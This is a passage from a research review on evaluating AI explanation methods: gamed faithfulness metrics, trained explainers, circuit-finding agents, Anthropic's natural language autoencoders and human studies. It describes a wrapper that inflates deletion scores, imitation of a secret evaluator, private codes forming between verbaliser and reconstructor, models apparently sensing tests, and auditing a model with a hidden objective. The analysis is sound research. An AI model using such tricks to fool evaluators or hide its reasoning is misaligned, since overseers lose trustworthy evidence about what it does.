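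An explanation method cannot search for the explanation that maximises its score if the evaluator has information that the method lacks. Classifiers are tested this way, since they never see the test labels. Planted cues allow the same kind of test for explanation methods. The method receives the model and the text, but only the evaluator knows which words determine the label, so no search over the model's outputs can compute the score in advance. However, such tests cover only the kinds of cue that researchers can plant and force a model to use.

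### Raising the score by changing the model

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues changed the model but kept the explanations the same. A text with its key words removed looks nothing like an ordinary document, and neither do a few key words on their own, so they put a second network, a case detector, in front of the classifier. For a two-class task, it chooses among five cases: an intact text, the highlighted words from a positive or negative text, and the remainder of a positive or negative text.

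The wrapper passes intact text to the original classifier, so the prediction and the highlights stay the same. It outputs complete confidence in the matching label when given only the highlighted words, and zero confidence in that label when given only the remaining text. Suppose the classifier is 70 per cent confident in its label for a review, and 40 per cent confident once the highlighted words are removed. Its comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With the wrapper, it is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, the highest value possible for that review.

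The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews, where the highlights were the top 10 per cent of tokens.

| Highlights chosen by | Original model | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's F1 score was 92.4 in every case. Random highlights on the wrapped model scored far better than LIME's highlights on the original model. This worked even though the detector's accuracy on this dataset was between 85 and 94 per cent. On some other datasets the F1 score fell by about a point, probably because the detector sometimes mistook an intact text for a damaged one.

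The score is technically correct for the wrapped model, whose output collapses when the highlighted words are removed. But it collapses because the missing words trigger the detector, and removing randomly highlighted words has the same effect. Users who give the model only intact texts would never see this behaviour. A model trained on masked text would respond more sensibly to missing words, but a dishonest developer could still put a detector in front of it.

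Hsia and colleagues' wrapper is a deliberate trick, and they do not show that anyone has used one to inflate a published score. The trick matters most for claims that one model is easier to explain than another, because there the developer controls both the model and the explanation. It also matters for developers who train a model to get better deletion scores. Such training rewards any change in how the model responds to damaged text, so it could produce similar behaviour without anyone intending it.

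### When the evaluator's secret is easy to copy

EVAL-X, an earlier metric, is designed to detect explanations that merely encode the answer. In an extreme case, an explanation might highlight a full stop for every positive prediction and a comma for every negative one. EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator model on randomly masked texts with their true labels, then checks whether it can predict the label from the highlighted words alone. The evaluator's accuracy should drop sharply if only a full stop is highlighted, because a full stop should contain no information about the label.

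Hsia and colleagues beat this test in two ways. In one, they took the label the classifier predicted and highlighted the words in the text that were most typical of it in the training data. With ten words, the evaluator was right 83.7 per cent of the time, which was just enough to pass, compared with 92.5 per cent for the classifier on full texts. With 100 words, the evaluator reached 92.4 per cent. These words are real evidence for the label, so the evaluator was right to use them. But the method ignores how the classifier reached its prediction, and would highlight the same words for any classifier that gave the same answer.

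In the other experiment, they trained four imitations of the evaluator and highlighted the words that led most of them to the desired label. With a single word chosen this way, the real evaluator reached 84.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier. The real evaluator's weights were secret, but its training recipe and data were not, so anyone could build a close copy. Withholding information from an explanation method helps only if the method's developers can't reconstruct that information.

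### Training an image explainer on deletion and insertion

In *Learn to Rank*, published in April 2026, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues trained a network to produce heat maps with good deletion and insertion scores. It receives an image and a class, and training minimises

loss = deletion score − insertion score

plus a small penalty for isolated bright spots. The difficulty is that both scores depend on the order of the pixels. A tiny change to the map usually leaves the order as it was, so the gradient is zero and training has nothing to follow.

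Schinagl and colleagues replaced the strict ranking of image regions with a soft one. The program computes how closely each region's score fits each place in the ranking, then rescales the resulting table until every row and every column adds up to one. A region might then belong 70 per cent to the top ten, in which case the deletion test fills it with a blend of 70 per cent replacement image and 30 per cent original. Because regions are no longer either kept or replaced outright, small changes in the map produce small changes in the test score.

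They also tried to stop the network from exploiting weaknesses in the classifier. A network trained on single pixels could learn patterns that disrupt the classifier without being evidence for the class, so they ranked the squares of a grid instead and varied the grid's size and position at random.

The evaluation covers 50,000 photographs and includes TIS, which removes sets of image patches, and MDA, which searches for a high-scoring order of patches separately for each image. It also uses three measures that played no part in training. MAS is a version of insertion and deletion that also takes into account the size of each attribution. ROAD is the deletion test that fills gaps with estimates from neighbouring pixels. The last measure compares the maps with outlines of the objects. Higher is better in every column.

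| Method | Insertion − deletion | MAS | ROAD | Match with object outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 0.473 | 0.471 | 0.555 | 0.790 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.796 |
| TIS | 0.496 | 0.230 | 0.543 | 0.705 |
| ViT-CX | 0.396 | 0.174 | 0.463 | 0.678 |

The explainer did well on all of them, and ROAD is useful evidence because it replaces pixels in a different way. But the explainer's lead over TIS on ROAD is small, and both MAS and ROAD test the effect of removing pixels. The object outlines measure plausibility. An optional refinement step, which adjusts the explainer to each test image with the same loss, raised the first result from 0.473 to 0.527. That gain is hard to interpret as fidelity, because the method is then optimising the score on the same image used to calculate it.

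A test of transfer between networks raises a further doubt. Schinagl and colleagues used an explainer trained for one vision transformer to explain another. It scored 0.650 on the second network, lower than the 0.715 of the explainer trained for that network but higher than the 0.624 of MDA, which had optimised its maps for that network. Schinagl and colleagues suggest that the two classifiers may rely on much the same evidence. Alternatively, outlining the main object accurately may be enough for a high score on either classifier. The explainer is well equipped to do that because it builds on a large pretrained vision model, and without refinement it does not examine the classifier's computation for the image.

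Schinagl and colleagues also tested the explainer with a planted cue. They retrained the classifier with a small white circle in every training picture of sunglasses, then applied an explainer that had learned from the original classifier. Its first maps highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. After up to five refinement steps with the new classifier, the maps shifted to the circle. This is better evidence for the refinement than another deletion score would be, though they show only a few example images and give no success rate. The test also shows that a trained explainer goes out of date when the model changes. They acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for the quality of an explanation.

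### An agent that learns to find circuits

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used a circuit's fidelity score as the reward for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn more. In this study from May, the agent removes connections from GPT-2 Small. The network has about 32,000 of them, which is too many for the agent to handle, so a version of attribution patching first selects 3,000 candidates for each behaviour. At each step the agent can cut up to 30 connections, cut all the remaining ones from a single component, or stop. The fidelity score is

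f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL measures how far the circuit's predictions differ from the full model's, and KL_cut is its value when every connection is cut. The reward is the change in

w × (1 − k/K) − λ × max(0, τ − f)

after each step. Here k is the number of connections left and K is 3,000. The first term pays the agent for making the circuit smaller. The second is a heavy penalty that applies only when the fidelity falls below a target τ.

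Khadka trained one agent on variants of three well-known behaviours, including indirect object identification, and tested it on seven others, such as completing acronyms and choosing the right pronoun. Because a high score might only mean that the agent had found a way to satisfy the reward, he added three tests:

- **Ground-truth recovery:** does the circuit include the components that researchers had found by hand? For the six new behaviours with a published list, it included between 7 of 8 and all of them.
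- **Necessity:** does the behaviour disappear when an evaluator removes the circuit from the full model? Fidelity fell to between −0.05 and 0.04.
- **Specificity:** does a random circuit of the same size work? Fidelity was 0.00 for every behaviour.

Recovery is the most independent of the three, because the reward contains no information about the published components. But the circuits have 480 to 1,175 connections, and GPT-2 Small has only 156 attention heads and MLPs. In a random selection of 480 connections, each component would appear about six times on average. If one connection is enough for a component to count, a random circuit would also recover most of the published components. The test would be more informative if it also counted the components in the circuit that are not among the published ones.

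The other two tests are easy to pass. Removing hundreds of useful connections will usually destroy a behaviour, and random circuits this small rarely work. Khadka also ran a more demanding test, comparing the agent's circuits with circuits of equal size built from the connections that attribution patching had ranked highest. The agent's circuits were at least as faithful for nine of ten behaviours, so the agent had learned something beyond the ranking it started from. However, Khadka reports that ACDC, which tests connections one by one, was a better search method than the agent, finding smaller, similarly faithful circuits for nine of the ten behaviours.

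The agent makes sixteen attempts at each behaviour and keeps the circuit with the highest fidelity. Geng and colleagues found with other search methods that the KL score can favour the worse of two circuits, so the agent may keep the wrong one. More attempts would not fix this, since the mistake occurs when the program chooses among the circuits it has found.

### Testing on scores that training did not use

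The simplest safeguard is to train on one metric and test on another. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah (2026) trained two language models to mention the factors that affected their answers. Cheah inserted random words or a user's opinion into questions and rewarded explanations that mentioned the insertion when it affected the answer. The correlation between an insertion's effect on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. It reached 0.691 on tasks that were not in the training data, so the skill the models learned carries over to new questions. But Cheah used the same metric for training and testing, so the figures cannot show that the explanations became more faithful in other respects.

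Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, measured how far such gains spread. They studied the reasoning that language models write before answering. Four of their tests alter this text and measure the effect on the model's confidence in its answer. Confidence should fall when the reasoning is cut short, given a mistake or replaced with meaningless symbols, and stay the same when it is reworded. Another test makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes.

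For each question, Sun and colleagues sampled several pieces of reasoning, ranked them with one test, and trained the model either to imitate the best or to prefer it to the worst. Training on one of the four text-based tests improved the result on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the tests were unrelated, about 36 of each 72 would improve by chance, so the tests are related but far from interchangeable. Training on the inserted-mistake test made the rewording result worse in 8 of 12 cases. Training on the unlearning test improved results on other tests more often, in 47 of 55 comparisons.

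One combined model shows why a held-out test is useful. Sun and colleagues merged two versions of Llama, one trained on shortened reasoning and one on meaningless symbols. The merged model's score rose from 0.12 to 0.38 on the shortening test and from 0.15 to 0.38 on the symbol test, and its score for inserted mistakes more than doubled. On rewording, where the ideal score is zero, it moved from −0.02 to −0.04. A model that had only become more sensitive to any disturbance of its reasoning would show a similar pattern. The change on rewording is small, so this is only a possibility, but the other three tests could not have revealed it because they reward sensitivity.

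A held-out metric is a weaker check when it resembles the training metric. Privileged information provides a stronger check, as long as it stays private. A system under test may already know published answers, especially if it is a language model that may have read about a famous circuit during training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that agreement between AI agents and human-written explanations of circuits can hide deeper problems. Evaluators can reduce this risk by planting new cues for each round of testing.

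Evaluators should also test explanations that ought to score badly. Random rankings exposed the faulty insertion metric and showed how much the wrapper had inflated comprehensiveness. For circuits, *CircuitKIT* reports how many standard deviations a circuit's score lies above the average for random circuits of the same size. Deliberately bad explanations can reveal faults that random ones don't. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), Poppi and colleagues built an absurd heat map called Fake-CAM that outscored leading methods on existing metrics.

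*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) gives a similar example for explanations written in prose. A common test inserts a word into the input and, if the prediction changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. The paper proves that a classifier that guesses at random gets a perfect score if its explanation repeats the whole input, because the explanation then always includes the inserted word. Cheah's correlation avoids this fault because such an explanation mentions every word, whether or not it affected the prediction.

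These controls do not protect against someone who tunes the test itself. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) used a program to search the commonly used settings of a deletion test for those that most favour one method over its rivals. On images of handwritten digits, where lower scores are better, the plain gradient scored 20.23 and layer-wise relevance propagation scored 25.19 when noise replaced the pixels. With blurring, the gradient did worse, scoring 22.96 against 19.31. Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend ranking the methods under many settings and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to benefit from a single convenient setting, but someone still has to choose which settings to include, and it is safest to do so before seeing any results.

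## Explanations trained to reconstruct activations

Schinagl and colleagues trained their image explainer on deletion and insertion scores. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic did something similar for a language model's activations, but with a different score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), they trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder. A description scores well if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

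### From activation to text and back

Let h be the list of numbers that a language model holds for one token at one layer. The verbaliser, a copy of that model, receives h where the embedding of a word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's lower layers, reads z without access to h and outputs a list of numbers, AR(z). Training adjusts both to reduce

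loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

over many activations and descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. The scale is the same as for Selbæk and Hammer's R², from 0 for always giving the average to 1 for a perfect reconstruction. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

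The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

This training did not work when both models started as plain copies, because the verbaliser wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read extracts of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained both models on these guesses, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training, which penalised drifting too far from the initial writing style, raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

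### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Reconstruction is an attractive proxy because it requires no labels or human raters, only a measure of the distance between the original activation and its reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents it as a substitute for checking descriptions directly, which nobody can do.

The verbaliser also works without a question, so its descriptions can include things that researchers would not have asked about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

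However, the loss does not require a description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the description need not even be readable or related in meaning to the activation. If the verbaliser wrote "a passage about dogs" for every recipe and "a passage about ships" for every contract, the reconstructor, which trains alongside it, would learn what these phrases stand for, and the loss could be just as low as with accurate descriptions. The verbaliser could also copy the input. The copy would be true of the text, and the reconstructor could recompute the activation from it, but a reader would learn nothing about what the model had done with the text. A length limit prevents the verbaliser from copying long inputs in full.

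In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) conclude that a good reconstruction shows only that the text is enough to identify the activation. A library shelf mark likewise identifies a book without describing its contents.

The score can also fail to improve when a description adds true information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with activations of length 1 that are equally likely to point right, left, up or down. If the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared errors in the four cases are 0, 4, 2 and 2, an average of 2. If the description correctly identifies the activation as horizontal, only right and left remain, with errors of 0 and 4. The average is still 2, even though the description has ruled out half the possibilities.

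### Anthropic's independent checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not rely on the reconstruction score alone. In one check, they edited descriptions and used the result to steer the model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference Δ between the two outputs. They then added it to the model's activation:

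h_new = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

In another experiment, a system prompt offered Opus a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, Opus gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. This result is more convincing than the rhyme experiment because the edit did not contain the answer it produced. But the original behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

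Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a change in activation that affects the model. They give little support to the rest of the description, because subtracting one version from the other largely cancels what the two share. The description of the couplet contained invented quotations, for example, which would have made little difference to the steering. Šekrst and Geld add that the model may respond to the added vector as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers carry a penalty. In that case, the result would not show that the original activation encoded a belief about rewards.

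A similar doubt applies to descriptions suggesting that Claude suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found such descriptions on 26 per cent of problems from a coding benchmark and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The rate usually fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards suspicion and fell when they steered it away. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation representing only how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same ways.

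Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured whether descriptions become more informative during training, using five tests where they could anticipate what the activation should contain. Scores improved for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly, as when Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent on one classification test. In November, Bazzani and Mossing found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that such gains need not last. With Qwen3-8B, scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying the period in which a book was written and the method behind a mathematical answer, though reconstruction kept improving.

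The auditing test used the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective from the 2025 auditing game. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor using the verbaliser found the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held what that model had learned from the invented documents. Its descriptions could have come partly from this knowledge instead of the activation. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to find the objective, but it weakens the result as a test of fidelity. Giving the verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku would help to separate the two sources.

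### How many of the claims are false

Descriptions often include checkable claims about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract these claims and compare them with the text. For Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about the theme were true, compared with 28 per cent of claims naming a person, place or other entity and 24 per cent of claims about finer details. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Claims that reappeared at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes rather than trusting single details.

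Lek and colleagues obtained worse results on open models. They checked four systems that Anthropic had released and found that the text contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. When they trained new systems on three models, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved.

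The descriptions were still useful. Given only a description from one of the released systems, a language model picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. A description can get names wrong and still convey the text's topic, style and last few words.

Checking a description against the text is only a proxy for checking it against the activation. One description of a passage on Korean history mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage did not name. These are the royal annals of the dynasty the passage was about, so the model may well have represented them while reading. That explanation is less plausible for a random wrong surname.

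### Training on deliberately false descriptions

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, which Lek and colleagues cite, tested how much the initial guesses matter. The experimenters used Anthropic's released code but changed Claude's instructions for writing the guesses. In one version, every guess ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to add this to all its descriptions, then dropped it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it took up space in the length-limited descriptions without helping the reconstructor.

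In the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but entirely false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. The researchers trained one system on false statements like this and another on normal ones, then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts.

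| Initial guesses | FVE at the end | Claims true of the text before reinforcement learning | Claims true of the text at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two systems reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made true claims roughly ten times as often as the other. In the normal system, training on reconstruction made the descriptions less accurate than its initial guesses. In a quick follow-up, a system that began by trying to quote the last 64 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.67, and its descriptions read like loose imitations of the original passage.

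The experimenters offer two hypotheses, which could both be true. The first is that a few true details may be enough for a good reconstruction, since even the false guesses usually quoted the last word correctly. A system trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, supports this by reaching 0.67. The second is that the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn, as in the example of dogs and recipes.

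Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and the experimenters used 20,000 documents where Anthropic's configuration used 100,000, so their figures may not carry over to larger systems. The system for Opus 4.6 made true claims far more often than either Qwen system, though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. A high FVE is therefore a poor sign of accurate descriptions, both across different models and between two versions of the same model.

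### Changing one claim at a time

If the reconstructor depends on a claim, changing that claim should make the reconstruction worse. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tried this on 1,517 specific claims from a released system for Qwen2.5-7B. The test measures

effect = r(description) − r(description with one claim changed)

where r is a reconstruction score rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1. The original descriptions averaged 0.84, but only about 2 per cent of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

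*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) used the reconstructor to choose between descriptions of an activation. The verbaliser's description beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a copy of itself with one claim altered, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright", only 60.2 per cent of the time, about one and a half standard errors above chance.

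Denamganaï had to assume that the verbaliser's original description was true. Lek and colleagues found that 93 per cent of the claims from Anthropic's released system for Qwen2.5-7B were unsupported or contradicted. If the descriptions Denamganaï tested were similarly inaccurate, many comparisons were between two false claims, and even an ideal judge would have had no reason to prefer the original. The result confirms that changing a single claim barely affects reconstruction, but it may underestimate how well the reconstructor can distinguish a true claim from a false one.

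Dingeto also built artificial texts in which the correct content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A separately trained reconstructor hardly responded to this wording, though it still responded to true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for such codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and found only small losses. Using a second reconstructor is a better test, because a paraphrase keeps the same false claim and so would not reveal a code in which "dogs" stands for recipes.

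### Rewarding true claims

A direct fix is to reward the verbaliser for accuracy. The forum post *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward* describes a trial on Qwen 3.6-27B, where about 90 per cent of specific details had no support in the text. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the general themes lowered it by 0.072. Dingeto's seemingly conflicting result came from changing one claim at a time, which has little effect if several details carry overlapping information, just as deleting a word has little effect if a synonym remains.

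The new reward adds the share of names and numbers in the description that also appear in the text. If the verbaliser mentions "Jake" and "17" and only "Jake" appears in the text, the share is 0.5. Over 800 steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. Accuracy could therefore improve substantially without making reconstruction worse.

The rise is weaker evidence of fidelity because training rewarded the same share that the test measured. The check also only matches strings, so if the text is "Alice lent Bob a book", a description in which Bob lends the book to Alice gets full marks. A verbaliser can also score well by repeating names from the text, even if the model wasn't using them.

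Bazzani and Mossing used a language model as the fact-checker instead. It compared each description with the text and with several continuations the model might write, then scored the description's accuracy from 1 to 9. When they used this score as a reward throughout training, the verbaliser learned to avoid mistakes by being vague. For example, it described an announcement about Korean classes at a university as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". Using the reward only for a final 50 steps made the claims more accurate with little added vagueness, though the descriptions became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had injected into the activations.

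More accurate descriptions may still not explain behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the system made the descriptions better at this. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. That would also fit the finding by Karvonen and colleagues that no such tool improved predictions of natural behaviour.

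### Changing what the system learns to rebuild

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task. Their version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. In the example with four directions, a noisy copy might lie halfway between right and up. The true description, "horizontal", now earns a reward because it rules out up.

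The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84 to 72 per cent for Qwen, from 78 to 61 for Gemma and from 81 to 73 for Apertus, a Swiss open model. Accuracy on questions about the text stayed within about a point of the ordinary system's. But most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that a better reconstruction signal does not guarantee true descriptions.

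Dingeto tried two other fixes, and both failed. Rewarding the verbaliser for claims that affect the reconstruction raised the reward, but mainly because the verbaliser merged and rearranged its sentences. Training the target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions erased information, because the easiest way to match an incomplete description is to remove whatever it leaves out.

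Dingeto's preferred method, RECAP, also trains the target model, but towards facts from outside it:

loss = language-modelling loss + w × loss of the added predictors

The added predictors are linear functions that read chosen facts from the activations, such as whether a certain word occurred recently. Training them together with the model keeps those facts easy to read. On the artificial texts, newly trained verbalisers then described the chosen facts almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared.

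The results were more modest on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The words the verbaliser named were in the text 44 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent without RECAP. A separate linear classifier, or probe, recovered the same facts from the activations much more reliably. Dingeto then simulated an attacker who replaces a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the replacement that least harms the reconstruction score. The attacker avoided about 87 per cent of the usual penalty. The probe still gave the true word a higher score than the false one about 95 per cent of the time with RECAP, but did no better than chance without it.

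This protection covers only the facts that developers choose in advance. They also have to build it in during training, so an auditor cannot use RECAP to explain an existing model without changing it. And the probe checks what an activation stores, which may not be what the model uses. When Dingeto altered the stored facts in Pythia, the model's behaviour hardly changed, so a description that the probe confirmed could still be about information that had almost no effect on the output.

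## Studies with people

A program can compute reconstruction, deletion and circuit scores without anyone reading the explanation. These scores do not measure whether people understand the explanation or draw false conclusions from it. A heat map may mark exactly the pixels a network used, but a doctor may still not know what about those pixels mattered.

Some researchers ask people to rate, for example, how convincing an explanation is or how well they feel they understand the model. Others give people a task, such as predicting the model's next answer, and measure whether explanations help. Ratings are easy to collect, but they measure how plausible an explanation seems. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants reported better understanding and more trust when visual explanations came with text written by a language model. Fluent but false text might have raised both ratings just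 as much.

### Trust in wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of image classifiers with 50 people each. They tested Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations. Two of these, BagNet and ProtoPNet, also appeared in the FunnyBirds tests. The third, ProtoTree, compares parts of an image with patches from training images in a series of yes-or-no steps. The researchers hid the class names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

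In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. The table shows how often they judged the prediction to be right.

| Method and images | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
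| Grad-CAM, objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions in every study. The studies had no comparison group without explanations, so some of this trust may come from a general tendency to believe a computer. The explanations may also have been faithful, since an accurate account of how a model made a mistake can be convincing. But the results are strong evidence against using ratings to decide whether a model can be trusted, because people believed wrong predictions only 2 to 20 percentage points less often than right ones.

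In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the network was right and 26.4 per cent when it was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because a faithful explanation should make the network's choice look best supported even when it is wrong.

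Kim and colleagues also asked which class the network had chosen, which is a fairer test of what people learned about the model. When the network misclassified a bird, participants identified its choice 53.6 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM and 30.0 per cent with BagNet. BagNet always chooses the class whose heat map has the highest total, so the four maps contain the answer, but people apparently could not compare the totals by eye.

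Participants also overestimated their own understanding. They rated it 3.8 out of 5 on average after the task, and 3.5 once they had seen their results.

### Learning to predict a model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether explanations teach people a rule they can apply to new images. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without any heat maps, so an explanation could not help simply by giving away the answer. Each person did this three times, with new examples each time. The score after K examples is

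utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

People who had seen ten examples with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 85.7 per cent of one classifier's outputs, compared with 66.2 per cent for people who had seen no maps. The utility is 85.7/66.2 = 1.29.

The study recruited 1,150 people, and 723 passed the checks for attention and understanding. It used three classifiers. One distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, another distinguished two plant families by their leaves, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The control group saw maps of visually striking areas, computed without the classifier. The table gives the overall utility across the three rounds.

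| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Smoothed gradient | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and the smoothed gradient gave statistically significant help with the huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, the smoothed gradient and integrated gradients gave significant help with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

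Colin and colleagues then compared utility with a standard deletion score. They describe the relation as weak and possibly negative. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to people, so a researcher who chose by deletion score alone could pick a method that helps people very little.

Fidelity may still matter for usefulness despite this result. Deletion scores have faults, so a method with a good score may not be especially faithful. The comparison also includes only six methods for each classifier, and with six points, even a correlation of 0.8 would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

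The foxes may show a limit of heat maps in general. A map can show that the network used the ears, but not whether it responded to their width, their colour or how pointed they were. Colin and colleagues found that heat maps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike, and for the foxes these areas looked very alike with every method. They tested this idea after seeing the results, so it needs a separate experiment. If it is right, a more accurate heat map would not help with the foxes, and people would need a different kind of explanation.

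### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly support these findings, and some extend them to the text that language models write. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which steps in a model's written reasoning affect later ones. They removed one sentence at a time from solutions to school mathematics problems and had the model regenerate a later sentence. For each of 50 questions, 80 people chose which of four sentences would change the later one if removed. The participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The most popular answer was right on only 40 per cent of the questions.

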